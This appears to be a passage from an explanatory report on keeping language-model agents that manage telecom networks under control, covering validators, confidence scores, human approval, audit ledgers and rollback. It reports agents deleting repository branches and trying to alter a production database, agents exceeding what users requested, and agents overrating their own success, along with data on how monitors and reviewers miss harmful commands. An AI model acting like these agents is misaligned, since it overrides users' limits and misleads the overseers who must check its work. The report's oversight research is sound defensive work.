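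Detecting indirect and implicit conflicts is harder because it requires knowing which settings affect which measurements. A tool called PACIFISTA gathers this information by running applications in a sandbox before deployment. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) points out that such methods depend on the quality of the profiles they build offline. This is a particular problem for language-model agents, which may take actions that never came up in the sandbox.

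The evidence for these tools is also thin. According to the survey *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026), one detector was tested on four artificial xApps, and another system was tested on 10,000 synthetic pairs of operator goals without running the applications.

### Relying on the agent's confidence

A simpler approach is to have the agent rate its confidence in each command and escalate any command rated below a threshold. Kinney (2026), in *The Agentic Network*, reports that the equipment maker Cisco considers confidence scoring one of the foundations of trust in autonomous networks. The mobile standards already have a field for a model's confidence in its decisions, but according to Sharma they use it to report performance, not to block anything.

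A useful confidence score has to be calibrated, which means the agent is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The score also has to discriminate, which means it is higher for right commands than for wrong ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its good commands from its bad ones.

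In *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*, Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on multiple-choice questions about telecom standards and software. When the smallest model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 along with its answer, it gave nearly every answer a 4 or 5, whether right or wrong. The team then had each model review its own reasoning in several separate passes and averaged the ratings.

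This improved calibration in every test, by 17% to 88%. Saenko and colleagues suggest that answers with an average of at least 4.5 could skip human review. The smallest model had no answers that reached 4.5. Only 73% of the answers that did were right for the middle-sized model and 78% for the largest, compared with about 70% and 74% of all their answers. If an operator skipped review for this group, about a quarter of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

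Agents that carry out longer tasks are also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and asked a second copy of each model to estimate whether the finished work was correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
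| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An operator could correct the averages by scaling the estimates down, but the estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. In a random pair of one successful and one failed task, the successful task had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates less overconfident. It also seemed to help Gemini and Claude separate successes from failures, although with 100 tasks this could be chance.

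*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A fixed confidence threshold could therefore escalate routine commands and let difficult ones through. *Nudgeability* (2026) found that confident or doubtful language changed how often models delegated a question, in some cases by more than 60 percentage points. These changes were only weakly linked to whether the models could answer the question. A confident sentence in an old incident report might have a similar effect on a network agent.

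Training can help a model estimate its own chance of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to match its confidence to the eventual outcome of each task. In one simulated environment, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Nobody has shown the same for network changes, where outcomes can take days to appear and harmful cases are rare.

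Even an agent trained to report its confidence well might not protect the idle cell, because it read the traffic correctly and that reading gave it no reason for doubt. Operators can reasonably add checks when an agent's confidence is low, but they shouldn't remove any because its confidence is high.

### Using a second model as a validator

A separate model may catch what the agent overlooked. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already has an automatic mode in which model-based classifiers approve actions in place of the user. The company's reasons include incidents in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and tried to alter a production database.

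The benefit of using two models depends on them making different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

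Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *ρ*),

where *k* is the number of validators and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *ρ* = 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Three validators with the same correlation would be worth 3 / 1.78, or about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

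Suppose each of GRV's three validators misses 10% of harmful commands. A simple way to model a correlation of 0.39 is to assume that the validators all reach the same verdict for a shared reason in 39% of cases, and judge independently in the rest. Harmful commands would then get through at these rates:

| Rule for approval | Independent validators | Correlated validators |
|---|---|---|
| One validator agrees | 10% | 10% |
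| Two of three agree | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| All three agree | 0.1% | 4.0% |

Requiring unanimity still helps, but it lets through about 40 times as many harmful commands as the calculation assuming independent errors predicts. Other patterns of shared error would give different figures. The average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a panel were wrong together on 3.3% of questions, while a standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted 0.11%.

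Kaddour and colleagues found a similar problem with agents. Before starting, the three models predicted whether they would complete each task. They all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models reviewed finished work for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Requiring unanimity also lets any one validator block everything. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) modelled panels of five validators. Under unanimity, bad work passed less than 1% of the time unless three or more validators approved everything regardless of quality. But a single validator that always objected stopped all good work, under this rule and three others. An operator would notice that blockage, but might not notice a wrong approval until customers lose service.

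Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one test but didn't remove the models' shared blind spot. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A smaller model from another company did no better than the original model.

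Giving validators different evidence would probably help more than running them on different models, as with the split between an agent and its executor. In Sharma's example, the validator that approved the shutdown looked at traffic, while the two that objected checked coverage. An operator can test a panel of validators with planted faults, like any other checker, and should count how often all of them approve the same harmful command.

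## What does human approval add, and when does it fail?

A human reviewer may know something that never reached the agent or the automatic checks. Cui and colleagues give planned maintenance, customer exceptions, escalation procedures and local risk tolerance as examples. Suppose the energy-saving agent proposes to switch off cell 2 at 2 a.m., and every check passes because a neighbouring cell covers the same streets. The engineer on duty may know that a crew will take that neighbouring cell offline at 2:30, that a nearby hospital has asked for no network changes this week, or that her manager wants no avoidable risk during a flood warning.

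An operator can put some of this knowledge into software. If a database held the maintenance calendar and the hospital's request, a program could check every command against them without fatigue. But the database will always lack some of it, such as something a colleague mentioned by phone an hour ago or a detail nobody expected to matter. Human approval adds most when the reviewer has this kind of knowledge and enough time to apply it. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary and the same traffic counter will tend to repeat the agent's mistakes, as a validator with the same evidence would.

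### Before each action, afterwards, or on a trigger

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe three common points at which a person can step in:

| Arrangement | How it works | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The agent waits until a person accepts the command | Rare changes that could do serious harm | Delays, and so many requests that people stop reading them |
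| Review afterwards | The agent acts, and a person inspects the result | Frequent changes that staff can undo | Harm can occur before the review |
| Escalation on a trigger | The agent acts alone until a rule calls for a person | A mixture of routine and risky work | If the trigger misses a command, nobody looks at it |

An irreversible operation, sensitive data, low confidence or a high risk band might trigger escalation. For the valley's idle cell, a reviewer would probably find nothing wrong afterwards, and escalation would help only if the trigger accounted for emergency coverage.

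People who work with agents combine these arrangements. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it as it worked.

Live monitoring is difficult when an agent works quickly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites, with each agent's written plan beside its actions on the screen. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions as a result.

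People may review a plan more carefully than they review single commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless but unwanted, so the gap doesn't measure safety. Still, an engineer can judge "repair this link tonight in four steps" more easily than forty separate commands. If she approves a plan, the executor should refuse any command that departs from it.

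### The research draft by Cui and colleagues

Cui and colleagues' framework is a working draft, not a standard, written for discussion in an internet research group on network management. In their design, a proposed configuration must pass a schema check before it joins the queue for human approval, and software also checks the agent's permissions. The operator then sees the configuration, the main reasons for it, a confidence score and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, such as how much packet loss will rise in the next hour.

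The operator can approve, reject, modify or defer the proposal. In the cell 2 example, the engineer could defer the shutdown until the crew has finished with the neighbouring cell. If she modifies a proposal, the system should run the automatic checks again, because they ran before her edit.

The audit record stores the time, the agent's identity, the operator's decision, the final command and the type of operation. It also stores the agent's inputs, such as the data, the retrieved documents and the choice of model, so investigators can reconstruct the decision.

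The draft's formal data model doesn't fully match this description. It lists only approval, modification and rejection, so software built from it couldn't record a deferral. It also has no field for the command's risk level, which the text requires in the record. The larger gap is that Cui and colleagues leave open what evidence to show operators, when to require a second approval and how to avoid automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

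### The radio-network rApp

The handover agent that Ngo and colleagues tested with a robot dog has a simpler approval step. After the operator approves new settings, separate software applies them. The model receives events in batches, which keeps a burst of handovers from overwhelming it and probably also keeps the operator from receiving a burst of proposals.

In the published dialogue, the operator asks which values the agent recommends, receives three numbers and types "Approve". The agent has explained why the old values were too sensitive, but the dialogue contains no simulation of the new ones, no list of affected phones and no plan for reversing the change. That may be enough for two indoor test cells, but on a public network the operator would be approving a change based on an explanation they had little means of testing.

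The values also show why a system should tie approval to an exact command. In the dialogue, the proposed signal offset is 4 decibels and the delay is 320 milliseconds. Ngo and colleagues report that the real update used an offset of 6 and a delay setting of 3. The difference may come from simplification or from the equipment's internal codes. But a reviewer can't confirm that the network received what she approved unless the approved values and the sent values appear in the same form.

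### Guarded Commits

In many systems, a person clicks "approve" in one program while another program holds the credentials to act. A log may then contain the words "Alice approved", but nothing stops the second program from running a different version of the action or acting without any approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

Their design stores each decision in a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not alter. The entry contains a hash of the approved change, which is a short digital fingerprint that would differ if anyone altered the change. It also identifies the reviewer, the evidence she saw and the version of the operator's policy then in force. Only one program holds the credentials, like the executor described earlier, and it acts only if four conditions hold:

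1. The workflow passed through the kind of approval that its path required. An approval given on a different path doesn't count.
2. The decision used the same policy version and the same state of the ledger that the system fixed when the workflow began.
3. The fingerprint of the change about to run matches the approved one. If the reviewer edited the change, only her edited version can run.
4. If the system reused an earlier approval, the circumstances match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. If an automatic rule made the decision, the rule's own checks passed.

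If an engineer approves a shutdown of cell 2 and the agent then changes the target to cell 4, the fingerprints no longer match, so the command can't run.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on recorded and artificial data. Their program for checking approval paths gave the right answer on all 999 artificial plans, including some where an approval was missing, of the wrong type or present on only some paths. They also converted 271,035 records of past reviews of code, translations and writing suggestions into the ledger's format. They reproduced the original content's fingerprint exactly in all 252,386 cases where that content was available.

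These tests show that the records and the path checker work as intended. The team didn't run the design in a live system, try to break into it or compare it with an existing approval process. The design also can't establish whether the reviewer made the right decision, so if the engineer approves the shutdown of cell 4, the system will carry it out. The fingerprint covers the change but not the state of the network, so the executor still has to check that network conditions haven't changed since the approval.

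### What the reviewer should receive

Bilal and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the exact change, its scope, the results of the checks, the remaining uncertainty, the rollout plan and the conditions for rollback. If an agent wanted to repair one of the city's two links at a time when each carried 45 Gb/s, the request might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Link A goes from "up" to "down" between 2 and 4 a.m. |
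| Checks passed | Schema, policy and routing; link B would carry 90 of its 100 Gb/s |
| Checks failed or not run | The city would lose its connection if link B failed; no program checked the works calendar |
| Scope | One city with 400,000 customers |
| Rollout plan | Move a quarter of the traffic at a time and wait five minutes after each step |
| Rollback triggers | Restore link A if link B exceeds 95 Gb/s for one minute |
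| Evidence | 1,200 transmission errors on link A in the past hour, read at 1:50 a.m. |
| Result of doing nothing | Errors will probably slow traffic during the morning peak |

The engineer's own knowledge is most likely to help with the third row. If she knows a crew will be digging near link B tonight, she can defer the repair. A screen that showed only the passed checks would give her no reason to think about link B.

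*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of a request matter. Eighty unpaid volunteers were divided among four versions of an approval screen, and each decided on 12 requests from an office agent, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had said an auditor could receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it had built the file from the full invoices several steps earlier.

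| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

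Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the screen that stated it could have led to anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

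A similar problem arises when a network agent that has switched off five cells tonight asks to switch off a sixth. A log would list the earlier shutdowns, but a clearer request would tell the engineer that the district is about to lose its last overlapping cell. The management system should write that warning from its own records, because the agent may not know the consequence or may describe it wrongly. Hossain and colleagues followed the same principle.

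Poor approval requests also cause trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### Why people accept wrong advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) credits the psychologists Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept of automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, an engineer makes the first kind of error if she approves a mistaken shutdown of cell 4 because the agent recommended it, and the second if she overlooks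 a failing router because the agent raised no alarm.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide limited attention. An engineer with three other alarms open has good reason to give less attention to a system that is usually right.

Human approval can also fail when disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that accepts a command with one click but requires a written reason for refusing it would probably make reviewers less likely to refuse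 a wrong command.

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand its human operators' problems instead of eliminating them. The machine does the routine work, while people have to watch it and take over when something goes wrong. This leaves them with the hardest cases and less practice in handling them.

Automation bias varies in strength. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine of the studies it collected and not in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their normal work. Three of the nine also had experts do such tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. Network engineers who review changes to their own network may therefore be less prone to automation bias than volunteers in an experiment.

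### How often people catch harmful actions

Anthropic ran the largest recent experiment on approving agents' commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after more than 50 requests.

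In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some defects made a visible test fail. Others passed every test the participants could run from the screen, so participants could find them only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated personal assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

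| Reviewers | Harmful or unwanted items | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 testers approving coding commands | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| 36 programmers checking an agent's code | Two hidden defects in six tasks | 39% |
| 80 volunteers approving office actions | Six unsafe requests out of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| 34 people approving every action of a personal assistant | Seven unrequested actions out of 18 | 59.6% |

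People did worst where harmful items were rarest. The studies differed in many other ways, so rarity may not be the reason, but the pattern is a concern for networks, where nearly all commands are harmless. Some misses also weren't really mistakes. In Yan's study, 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport, which many may have welcomed.

None of the reviewers were network engineers working on their own network. Anthropic's testers had no real project to protect, and the company has an interest in the result because it was making Claude Code's automatic mode the default. Even so, more than six in seven testers approved the command, which was meant to be obvious.

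The same experiment provides a rare measurement of what human approval adds to an automatic check. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%. Adding their approval would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had no local knowledge that the classifier lacked, so an engineer who knows about tonight's maintenance should add more, but one without such knowledge may add very little.

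Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a worse result for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include most changes to a telecom network.

Usage figures are harder to interpret than experiments. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Careful reviewers would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. An operator can't distinguish careful review from fatigue by the approval rate alone, so it needs to measure how often reviewers catch commands known to be harmful.

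Reviewers don't seem to know when they are missing something. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had found it. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, but very fast approvals are still worth auditing.

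Almost no evidence shows how well human approval works over months of real use. Bilal and colleagues found no study mainly devoted to the long-term performance of people who supervise an operational language-model agent. Nobody has yet measured how approval fatigue, shift handovers or network staff's skills change over a year of working with one.

### How many requests one reviewer can handle

Suppose an agent makes *N* proposals in a shift, each review takes *t* minutes, a share *q* of the proposals is harmful, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those. The work and the number of harmful commands that get through are

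review time = *N* × *t*, and missed commands = *N* × *q* × (1 − *c*).

Take 120 proposals in an eight-hour shift, 1% of them harmful, so that the agent proposes 1.2 harmful commands per shift. Suppose a quick look takes half a minute and catches 14%, while a careful review takes five minutes and catches 60%. The operator could also send only the 20 riskiest proposals for careful review. If its risk scoring places 90% of the harmful commands among those 20, the options compare like this:

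| Arrangement | Review time per shift | Harmful commands that run per shift |
|---|---|---|
| A quick look at all 120 | 1 hour | 1.03 |
| A careful review of all 120 | 10 hours | 0.48 |
| A careful review of the riskiest 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.55 |

The two catch rates are close to the lowest and second-highest results in the experiments, but the other figures are assumptions. Carefully reviewing every proposal would take longer than the shift. Reviewing only the riskiest 20 is almost as effective and takes a sixth of the time, but the result depends on the risk scoring. If the scoring placed only half of the harmful commands among those 20, 0.84 harmful commands would run per shift.

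None of these arrangements is safe enough on its own. With three shifts a day, the agent would propose about 1,300 harmful commands a year. A reviewer would have to catch 99.9% of them to let only one through. Automatic checks therefore have to remove most harmful commands before the reviewer sees them.

Those checks also change which commands reach the reviewer. If they stopped 95% of the harmful commands, about 66 a year would remain, and a reviewer who caught 60% would miss 26 of them. But these commands would have passed every automatic check, and they may look right to a person too. Testers caught 5% of the commands that Anthropic's classifier had let through, and at that rate the reviewer would miss about 62.

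### Time pressure and fast control loops

Requests also have to wait their turn. If *λ* requests arrive per minute and each takes *t* minutes on average, the reviewer is busy for a share *ρ* = *λt* of the time. In a simple model with random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait before a review begins is

*W* = *t* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

If each review takes five minutes, ten requests an hour keep the reviewer busy 83% of the time, and requests wait an average of 25 minutes. At 11 an hour the average wait rises to 55 minutes, and at 12 the queue grows without limit. An outage can produce dozens of proposals within minutes, so the queue is likely to be longest then, when quick repairs matter most.

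A reviewer can shorten the queue by reading less. This probably makes her miss more, although *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed. The effect may depend on the task.

The evidence also goes out of date while a request waits, so each approval should expire after a short time. The operator has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An energy-saving command can lapse, but for an urgent repair it is safer to call another engineer or use an action that staff have approved in advance.

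xApps act too fast for anyone to approve each command, so people can only set limits in advance and review some decisions afterwards.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare mistakes in a fast loop. A random sample of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of including a harmful one if 1 in 100 decisions is harmful, but only a 1% chance if 1 in 10,000 is. Reviewers will learn more from decisions that came close to a limit, reversed an earlier decision or preceded a customer complaint.

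### Loss of skill

Reviewers need many of the skills that engineers used to practise by doing the work the agent now does. They have to recognise a wrong diagnosis and, if the agent fails, repair the network themselves. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. She cited studies of industrial plants in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to keep correcting. Network repair is mostly mental work, but an engineer who hasn't traced a routing fault for a year may also need more attempts, and each attempt on a live network can do damage.

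In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An operator would therefore be unwise to assume that staff who have used an agent for years will be good at catching its mistakes.

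One of the 12 people interviewed for the same study felt that their coding skills were getting "rusty" because AI now generated all the code, which suggests how the loss might begin. Bilal and colleagues see a particular difficulty for junior staff, who may gain the most from an agent's guidance but be less able to notice a plausible error. If an agent handles all the simple faults, new engineers also lose the cases their predecessors learned from.

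### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The sharp fall in the catch rate after 50 requests suggests that operators should limit how many each person receives. But fewer requests don't necessarily improve decisions. In one version of Yan's experiment, an automatic reviewer cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 while still sending people all seven unwanted actions. People stopped 53.9% of these, slightly less than the 59.6% stopped by others who had to review every action. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

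In another version, participants wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask. The average number of requests fell to 10.9, but protection weakened, and only 40% of the unwanted actions were stopped. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. An operator writing rules for its agents should settle as many cases in advance as it safely can, because each "ask" leaves the decision to a busy engineer.

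Skipping reviews can work for narrow, well-understood cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues used their records to estimate the effect of skipping some reviews automatically. For computer code, reusing earlier decisions on identical changes and automatically letting documentation changes through would have avoided 8.5% of reviews, and only about 1% of the skipped decisions would have differed from the human reviewer's. A rule for short, supposedly low-risk translations did much worse, because people had edited about 63% of the texts it would have let through. An operator can run the same test on its past change requests before removing an approval step.

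### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes, and the same is true of validators. Two people who each catch 60% of harmful commands would together miss 16% if their mistakes were independent, but 40% if they missed exactly the same commands.

The second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge from the first. For a cell shutdown, the first reviewer could be the engineer on duty and the second a radio planner with the coverage map. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own, because a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved may look less carefully.

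None of the experiments above tested a second human reviewer. Guarded Commits allows only one decision at each approval point, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave rules for several reviewers to future work. Because the benefit is uncertain and a second review adds a lot of work, it makes sense to reserve it for commands that could take down a region or remove emergency service.

The first reviewer can also become more independent of the agent. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. An engineer could look at the alarms and write down the likely cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis. This takes extra time, so it suits major changes better than routine ones. Explanations from the agent are less reliable because they can increase over-reliance. They reduce it mainly when checking the answer is easier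 than working it out from scratch.

### Planted errors

Operators can measure reviewers' catch rate *c* directly by occasionally putting a known harmful command into the queue, just as they can test automatic checkers with planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted commands, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish careful review from habitual clicking. The test has to be harmless whatever the reviewer decides. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request never ran the dangerous command. A network operator would also need to keep planted commands from reaching the executor.

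Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 50% of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, so the real drop could be much less steep.

Feedback on missed errors may have a more lasting effect. Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their earlier programs performed. Practice could explain some of this improvement. An operator should still tell reviewers soon after each test what they missed and which item on the screen would have revealed it.

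### Manual drills

Bilal and colleagues suggest that regular manual exercises, training on recorded incidents, and audits in which staff reconstruct the reasons for a past change may slow the loss of skill. Nobody has tested these measures on teams that work with language-model agents, though the link between programming skill and catching defects gives them some indirect support.

As a drill, engineers could diagnose and repair faults themselves for one shift a month while the agent only watches. The operator can compare their repair times with those from before it introduced the agent. The operator should also practise losing the agent suddenly halfway through a change. The engineer who takes over then has to find out which commands have already run, which fault the agent had diagnosed and which step is safe to take next. If she can't work this out from the records, the operator needs better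 records before it gives the agent more authority.

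## How can a bad command be contained and undone?

Some harmful commands will pass every check. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 120 proposals a shift, dozens of harmful ones a year got past both the automatic checks and the reviewer. An operator can still limit how much of the network such a command reaches and how long its effects last.

### Staged rollout

Suppose an agent proposes new handover settings for 2,000 cells. In a staged rollout, the executor applies them to five cells, then 50, then 500, then the rest, and waits after each group. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe a system that checks every code and configuration change in this way as it reaches Meta's live servers. A mobile operator could adapt their procedure in five steps:

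1. Choose the first sites. They should include each type of equipment, carry normal traffic and have neighbours that overlap with them. The operator also picks a control group of similar cells that keep the old settings, far enough away that the change doesn't push traffic onto them.
2. Choose the health measures, such as dropped calls and failed handovers. These should cover neighbouring cells too, because a bad handover setting can do its damage next door. Meta's system similarly checks services that depend on the changed one.
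3. Wait. Crashes show up within minutes, but some faults appear only after hours of traffic.
4. Apply a stop rule. It can be a fixed limit or a comparison with the control group, which allows for busy evenings because both groups have them. The rule must also cover missing data, and a cell that stops reporting should count as a failure.
5. Widen or reverse the change. Most of Meta's pipelines reverse a failed change automatically, and some pause and call an engineer.

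KL and colleagues found that false alarms from checks on changes took more effort than the real faults the checks caught. Engineers stopped investigating alarms from checks that were often wrong, and each false alarm paused or reversed a change and delayed those queued behind it. In one year, Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by improving the default checks, which most teams never edited. Teams could also test a new rule on 30 days of past measurements before using it. Meta hasn't published how many faulty changes the checks missed, so the lower rate doesn't show that the checks got better at catching faults.

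### Test groups that miss a fault

A small first group limits the harm, but it also limits what the operator can learn. Suppose 0.5% of calls normally drop, and the new settings double that to 1%. The operator stops the rollout if drops exceed 1.5 times the normal number. If calls drop independently, the results are roughly:

| Calls in the test | Expected drops, normal | Expected drops, faulty change | Chance of stopping the faulty change | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
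|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 84% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 200 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Operators usually make changes at night because fewer customers would suffer, but a test also reveals least then because there are fewer calls. Five cells might carry 200 calls in an hour at 3 a.m. and 2,000 in an hour in the evening. A sensible compromise is to apply the change to the first group of cells at night and extend it to others only after that group has carried a busy evening. About 100 extra calls would drop before a bad change was detected with near certainty.

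A fixed timetable can hide this problem. *MANATEE* (2026) describes a platform that moves traffic to a new version of an xApp in steps of 5%, one every six minutes, over two hours. In the first step, the new version would receive about 180 messages at the lowest load tested, ten messages a second, and 18,000 at the highest. Waiting for a minimum number of messages before each step would make the test more consistent. The researchers used simulated radio messages and switched off the automatic stop to see how the system behaved under stress, so the tests don't show how well the rollout would catch a faulty xApp.

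More traffic won't reveal a fault if the first group lacks whatever triggers it, such as an old phone model. Five cells may carry no emergency calls all day, so the operator needs to place test calls. Some changes can't be divided, such as shutting down a single cell or changing a setting in a central database.

### The confirmed commit

NETCONF's confirmed commit, which reverses a change unless a second message confirms it before a timer runs out, limits how long a mistake lasts on one device. In the specification, RFC 6241, Enns and colleagues define how the device responds to each event:

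| Event before the timer runs out | What the device does |
|---|---|
| A confirming commit arrives | Keeps the new configuration |
| Nothing arrives | Restores the old configuration at the deadline, by default after 600 seconds |
| The session that made the change ends | Restores it at once, unless the client set the "persist" option |
| The device restarts | Restores it |
| The client sends a cancel message | Restores it at once |
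| Another confirmed commit arrives | Restarts the timer |

With "persist", the client attaches a token to the change, and any later session that presents the token can confirm or cancel the change. The behavior in the last row of the table could let an agent stuck in a loop keep restarting the timer, so the executor should cap the total time.

A command can cut the agent's own management connection. For example, at 2:00 a.m. the executor changes the route that carries a remote router's link to the management system. The router accepts the change, but the executor's next message gets no reply. The router restores the old route when it detects that the session has ended, or at 2:10 at the latest. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes this use of automatic rollback on the company's routers.

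If the executor had set "persist", the router would wait until 2:10 even after the session ended. *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a message from Kent to the standard's mailing list, explains that only the timer or a cancel message can then reverse the change. Customers behind the router might have no service for those ten minutes. A three-minute deadline would shorten the outage, but the deadline has to be longer than the tests before confirmation, or the router will reverse good changes too.

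The protection also depends on what sends the confirmation and when. If the agent confirms as soon as the device accepts a command, it has tested only the management link. A separate monitor should send the confirmation, and only after the service has passed its tests. For the idle cell in the valley, the monitor could require a successful test call to the emergency service from a phone there. With the cell off, the call would fail, so the monitor would send no confirmation and the cell would come back on. If the monitor crashed, the device would also revert, which is usually the safer outcome.

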